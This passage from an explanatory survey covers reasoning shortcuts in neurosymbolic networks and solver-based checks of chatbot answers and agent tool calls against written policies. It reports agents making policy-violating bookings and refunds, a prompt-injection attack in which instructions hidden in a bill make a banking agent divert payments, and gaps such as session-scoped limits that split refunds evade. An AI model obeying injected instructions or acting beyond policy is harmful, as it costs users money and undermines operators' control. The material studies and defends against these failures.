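| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |

A network that learns any of these satisfies both rules. More varied sums can remove the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues trained a network on pairs of digit images labelled only with the sum of the two digits, and it learned to read the digits correctly. A sum of 0 can only come from two 0s, so those pairs identify 0. A sum of 1 must then come from a 0 and a 1, which identifies 1, and so on.

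### Finding and removing shortcuts

To check a set of rules before training, Takemura and colleagues exclude the intended mapping and have a solver search for another that satisfies the rules. If the solver finds none, the rules determine the meanings. Otherwise, their repair program picks a symbol on which the two mappings differ, fixes its intended meaning with a label, and searches again.

In the example, fixing $n_0 = 0$ leaves the first two rows of the table, and fixing $n_1 = 1$ then leaves only the intended mapping. One label can't be enough, because it has four possible values and there are eight mappings to tell apart. In general, identifying one of $m$ mappings with $r$ possible meanings takes at least $\log_r m$ labels, rounded up. (The paper's introduction says that fixing $n_1 = 1$ leaves four mappings. That is the count when two groups may share a meaning; with one-to-one mappings,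 it leaves two.)

The team tested the method on eight tasks from a benchmark for reasoning shortcuts, and the table shows six of them. The solver stopped counting at 10,000 mappings, and the repair program started without the requirement that every symbol have a different meaning.

| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if one-to-one | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
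| Arithmetic (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Visual logic (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Visual logic (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

One or two labels were enough for the arithmetic tasks. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the program labelled every symbol, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels it used. However, it doesn't look for the smallest set of labels, which Takemura and colleagues prove is NP-hard to find. They used only two to eight artificial examples for each of the visual logic and driving tasks, and a full training set might rule out many of the shortcuts.

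Some shortcuts avoid triggering a rule instead of giving its symbols the wrong meanings. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, point out that a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network that never labels anything a shark always obeys the rule that every shark is a fish.

### Why training can keep the wrong meanings

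In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) studied how a network settles on one mapping when several fit. They trained simple classifiers on 24 photographs of birds and cats, in groups of four, and revealed only the number of cats in each group. The photographs can be labelled in 9,216 ways that match these counts. All 96 training runs matched every count with high confidence, but 93 of them mislabelled at least one photograph.

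In this kind of training, the system uses its current predictions to guess the missing labels and then learns from those guesses, so early errors can reinforce themselves. Gao and Jiang prove that, in a simplified version of the process, the labels can no longer change once the network gives a probability of more than one half to satisfying all the rules. The proof assumes that any two labellings that fit the rules differ in at least two places and that the training steps are small enough. They also continued each of the 96 runs in three different ways past that threshold, and no label changed.

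The errors carry over to new images. In a second experiment, with larger networks and 1,024 photographs, each additional percentage point of mislabelled training images lowered accuracy on new photographs by about one point.

Training can miss the intended meanings even when the rules allow no others. In another test, Gao and Jiang trained models on pairs of photographs, giving only the number of cats in each pair. A count of zero or two identifies both animals, but a count of one doesn't show which is the cat. When mixed pairs made up 98% of the training signal, 25 of 96 runs labelled every bird a cat and every cat a bird. At 90%, all the runs found the right labels. The reversed labels gave the wrong count for every pair of two birds or two cats, so a check against the training data would have exposed this failure, whereas a true shortcut would pass that check.

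### What helps, and what it misses

Extra rules help if they treat the symbols differently from one another. In the example with four groups, adding $n_0 < n_1 < n_2$ leaves only the intended mapping. If a Sudoku puzzle also requires different digits on the diagonals, enforcing that rule would expose more isolated misreadings. It would not expose a swap of 3 and 7, because it treats all digits alike.

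A few labelled symbols can rule out such swaps. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses networks that compare each input with typical examples of each concept, and reports large improvements on shortcut benchmarks with very few labels. But even when labels establish what the symbols mean, a network may still misread individual inputs, such as classifying a badly written 7 as a 1.

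Confidence scores can identify some of these cases if they are *calibrated*, meaning the network is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. The scores are more useful combined with the rules. Suppose the network gives the corner of the 4×4 puzzle a 60% probability of being 2, 30% of being 1 and 10% of being 3. The rules exclude 3, so the other probabilities rise to 67% for 2 and 33% for 1. A system that requires 95% confidence would abstain and ask for a better photograph or a human reader.

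Another option is to erase doubtful digits and let the solver fill them in, as in CASPER's Sudoku test. This is safe only if the remaining digits determine the solution. Erasing the corner digit here would leave two solutions.

Neither abstaining nor erasing helps when the network is confidently wrong, and training on rules can produce false confidence. Suppose a label has fixed $n_0 = 0$ in the example, so that $n_1$ and $n_2$ could be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. A network with no further information should give each value a probability of one half. But many systems treat the two predictions as independent, so these probabilities give a 50% chance that both groups get the same digit, which breaks the rule. Choosing either mapping with full confidence always satisfies the rule, so training rewards the network for picking one, even if it is the wrong one. Emile van Krieken and others showed in 2025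 that this independence assumption prevents networks from representing such uncertainty correctly.

The most direct test is to compare the network's readings with labels from people. A few labelled images are enough to show that a network has swapped 3 and 7, but detecting rare misreadings takes far more. To read 99 of 100 grids correctly, a network must read 99.97% of digits correctly. Showing this with 95% confidence would require it to read nearly 11,000 labelled digits without an error, and the result would apply only to images like those in the test.

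## Checking chatbot answers and agent actions against written policies

Sudoku has exact rules, but refund policies and limits on what an agent may do are first written in ordinary prose. Someone has to translate them into logic before a solver can use them. Unlike a misread Sudoku digit, which affects one puzzle, a mistranslated rule affects every case it applies to.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that uses language models to translate written policies into formal rules and then checks a chatbot's answers against those rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and the measurements below come from the 2026 revision by An, Bayless and colleagues. In its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon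 Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow "defined business rules". These guarantees apply to the encoded rules, which may differ from the customer's actual rules.

### From a document to a verdict

1. A language model goes through the policy passage by passage and writes variables, such as "months of service", and rules that connect them. A program merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The result is the *policy model*.
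2. People review the policy model. They can read the rules in structured English, trace each one back to sentences in the source, and run test questions. A program also flags contradictory rules and unused variables.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into *premises*, which are the facts of the case, and a *claim*.
4. If the translations agree, a solver compares the claim with the policy model.

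The solver asks whether the rules and premises leave room for the claim, and whether they leave room for its opposite.

| Claim possible | Opposite possible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Valid |
| no | yes | Invalid |
| yes | yes | Satisfiable (undetermined) |
| no | no | Impossible (the premises contradict the rules) |

If the translations disagree, or the policy model has no variables for what the chatbot wrote, the service reports that instead of a verdict. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the translation may contain errors, and the solver's verdict is reliable only if the translation is right.

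### Propagation, then search

In one of AWS's examples, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave. The chatbot says that a full-time employee who has worked for 18 months is eligible. To check this claim, the solver assumes that the employee is not eligible. The employee meets both conditions of the rule and so must be eligible, which contradicts the assumption and shows that the claim is valid. This is constraint propagation on variables with two possible values, where each step deletes "true" or "false" from a variable's options.

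Propagation alone can't determine whether the chatbot's answer is right in An and colleagues' example. A park charges $37.50 for admission in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar and are sold in multiples of five, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to everything. The chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough.

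The facts don't fix the number of credits, so the solver has to try values and backtrack when one fails. In simplified form, with no credits, the total is $35.75, which is too much. Five credits bring it to $39.74 and ten to $37.54, but with fifteen it is $35.34, and the visitor gets in. The chatbot's "no" is therefore undetermined, and the solver returns fifteen credits as a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, which An and colleagues asked, accepted the "no" because they assumed that credits could only raise the price.

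The service also allows formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers, and no program can decide every problem of that kind. The solver therefore can't decide every formula a policy could contain, and AWS warns that it may time out on such arithmetic.

### Thirty days from what?

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the language model writes

$$\text{refund allowed} \iff \text{days since purchase} \le 30.$$

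The shop counts the payment date as the purchase date. Two customers ask for a refund on 10 April, and the chatbot tells each that they can have one.

| | Paid | Delivered | Under the real policy | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery | 1 March | 20 March | refund due (day 21) | Invalid (day 40) |
| Delivery before payment | 25 March | 1 March | no refund (day 40) | Valid (day 16) |

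In the first case, the checker rejects a correct answer. If the shop has a language model revise rejected answers using the checker's feedback, that feedback will cite the wrong rule, so the revised answer will refuse the refund and the checker will approve the refusal. In the second case, the checker approves a violation.

A third customer asks who pays for return postage, which the policy doesn't mention, and the chatbot says the shop does. If the policy model has a variable for postage but no rule about it, the verdict is Satisfiable. If it has no such variable, the solver never receives the claim. An answer that also promises a refund may then get a Valid verdict for the refund, with a separate warning that part of the text wasn't translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which a student may hand in homework late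 "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether the note is fake, the claim can pass.

The automatic checks on the policy model would miss the wrong date, because the formula contradicts nothing. Test cases generated from the formula might not help either, since they would never mention delivery. A reviewer would have to compare the rule with its source sentence, or write a test in which the two dates lead to different answers.

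### What "99% soundness" measures

A strictly sound check makes no wrong approvals at all, but An and colleagues use "soundness" for a rate:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

The evaluation used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents and tested each pair three times, giving 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on answers that were wrong, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to derive from the document. Nobody had reviewed the policy models. The comparison included language models acting as judges, SelfCheckGPT (which checks for inconsistency between several sampled responses) and LINC (another system that translates text into logic).

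| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 28.0% |
| AWS, two of three translations agree | 99.2% | 14 | 16.9% |
| AWS, all three agree | 99.4% | 10 | 14.9% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 30 | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 118 | 86.3% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 1 | 6.6% |

The strictest AWS setting withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. The published counts don't separate the ones it called invalid from the ones it left undetermined. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%. The service's wrong approvals are more informative than this score. It approved 1.8% of the bad answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong.

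AWS advertised the service with "up to 99% verification accuracy". In the study's own table, accuracy in the usual sense (the share of all decisions that were right) is 42.4%.

All but one of the researchers worked at AWS, and the test set is not public. The researchers made most of the bad answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a correct answer, and they note that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes.

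The solver compares less well with the judges than its soundness figures suggest. With one translation, 7.8% of the service's approvals were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the three judges, which also approved more correct answers. Exact logic did not by itself reduce errors on this test, presumably because the language model's mistakes had moved into the translation. The improvement came from requiring multiple translations to agree. The solver does add an explanation that a person can check, since it identifies the rules behind a verdict or gives a concrete counterexample.

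### Why agreement leaves some errors

One model might drop a condition or confuse two variables when translating, but the other two are unlikely to make the same mistake. The solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently, and the service withholds a verdict when too few agree. Withholding these verdicts cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

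A single translation led to approval for 4.8% of the bad answers. If the errors were independent, three translations would all do so about 0.01% of the time, or 0.06 times in 558 decisions. Ten errors remained, which suggests that the translations share some causes of error. An ambiguous sentence can mislead all three models in the same way. All three also use the same policy model, so in the refund example they could agree on the purchase date and still apply the wrong rule.

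Checking the policy model by translating it back can miss similar errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a formula into English, translate that English into a second formula, and use a solver to compare the two. The refund formula would be translated as "within 30 days of purchase" and then back into the same formula, so it would pass. They therefore treat agreement only as evidence of a faithful translation. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the comparison had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in meaning as rules that passed. A survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), describes checking meaning as an open challenge.

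### What human review adds

An and colleagues also translated the airline Ryanair's refund policy and compared the raw version with one that reviewers had spent several hours correcting. On 62 test items, the corrected version reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But only 18 of the items were bad answers, so even though none were approved, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test items while making their corrections.

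The review exposed a typical translation error. The policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The language model had written both as rules without exceptions, so these passengers were both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver returned "Impossible" and identified the two rules. It could detect this error because the rules contradicted each other, whereas the wrong date in the shop's formula causes no contradiction.

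Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for delays of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, and only the airline can decide that.

Feedback from the checker can also improve the answers. On reviewed policies from six businesses, the share of answers with a Valid verdict rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision, mainly because the language model added missing conditions. Those verdicts came from the checker itself, so the figure doesn't show how many revised answers were right. The service only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to withhold answers that fail.

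### When "not forbidden" counts as permission

An agent that can cancel bookings or issue refunds needs a check before it acts. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, placed a solver between an airline's customer service agent and its *tools*, the functions it uses to read and change bookings. Before each tool call, a language model extracts the facts from the conversation, and the solver tests whether the policy, the facts and the action are consistent with one another. If they are, the call goes ahead, although the same result in the AWS service would leave a chatbot's answer undetermined.

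An incomplete rule can let a solver approve actions that the policy forbids. When Winston and colleagues had AWS's tool translate an airline's policy, one formula allowed cancellation if the customer had booked within the past 24 hours. People read that condition as "only if", but the formula didn't forbid later cancellations, so the solver allowed them. The team tightened the rules by hand. In the final test, the share of booking changes that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, though the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success rose slightly.

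Rules can also be too strict. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two that perform the login. The *NOMOS* compiler looks for such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the inputs they accept. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer because of such defects.

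With the surviving rules in force, the airline agent's violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed something, and the retail agent's fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made only 116 such calls instead of 353, yet it completed tasks more consistently. The system takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, because otherwise an agent could unlock an action by asserting that the customer had confirmed it.

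### Permitted steps, forbidden sequence

Suppose refunds totaling more than $500 on an order need a manager's approval, and an agent refunds $300 twice on the same order. A checker that examines each call separately permits both. It can stop the second refund only if it keeps a record of earlier refunds on that order.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules as formulas over the whole sequence of calls. The kind of rule determines what the checker must record.

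| Rule | What the checker must record |
|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 per order need approval | earlier refunds and approvals for each order |
| Check that no flight has departed before cancelling a booking | the order of calls, their inputs and their results |
| Take the refund amount from the booking record | which tool result each value came from |
| After writing a file, read it back | duties still outstanding |

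The last rule is the hardest to enforce. Writing the file breaks no rule at the time, and a checker that only blocks calls can't make the agent read it afterwards. Once the file is written, the agent may already be unable to comply, like the speeding car that a one-step check accepts. SOTERIA therefore has the agent write a plan first, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path to completion obeys the rules, including duties that come later. The agent may depart from the plan, or part of the plan may remain unproved, so a monitor also checks each call against the record during the task and blocks violations.

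In 207 tasks with each of four language models, SOTERIA recorded no violations. Rival systems avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best rival, at more than twice the cost per task. The absence of violations is less surprising than it seems, because the monitor enforces the same kind of formulas that define a violation, and breaking a rule that nobody had encoded would not have counted. He et al. wrote between 24 and 41 formulas per benchmark, then corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results.

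AWS sells a comparable product for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write rules in plain language, which the service converts into Cedar, a language for access rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that require earlier approval, limit repetitions or cap a running total. But these rules check only the history of a single session, and the customer's application has to supply the session's identifier. If the two $300 refunds are in different sessions, the running total starts again at zero.

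### Rules that resist exact statement

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that the tools in common agent tests carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids, and return no error. Violations therefore go unnoticed unless something outside the language model checks the calls. A second language model could do the checking, but Kong and colleagues object that its approvals would be only probably right. They accept language models as translators, provided that a sound symbolic check makes the final decision.

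Many rules are hard to check this way because, like "Treat upset customers with care", they have no obvious variables. In *PROBE* (2026), which audits an airline agent, fixed tests could decide 16 of the 20 policies, and the other four required a judgment about meaning. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) discarded 48% of the examples in standard translation benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and found that the main obstacle to formalising driving laws was missing vocabulary. AWS itself advises against using automated reasoning for subjective decisions that require human judgment.

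A designer can sometimes replace a vague aim with an exact rule that achieves most of it. A banking agent shouldn't obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, but no formula defines "hidden instruction". Yu and colleagues instead enforced a rule that the agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. With the rule, no attack succeeded in 288 attacked runs; without it, 46.5% did.

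In eight of those runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the account's history, which the substitute rule still allows. The rule also blocked a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker could put a number in a forged bill too, so the agent would have to ask the user to confirm the number.
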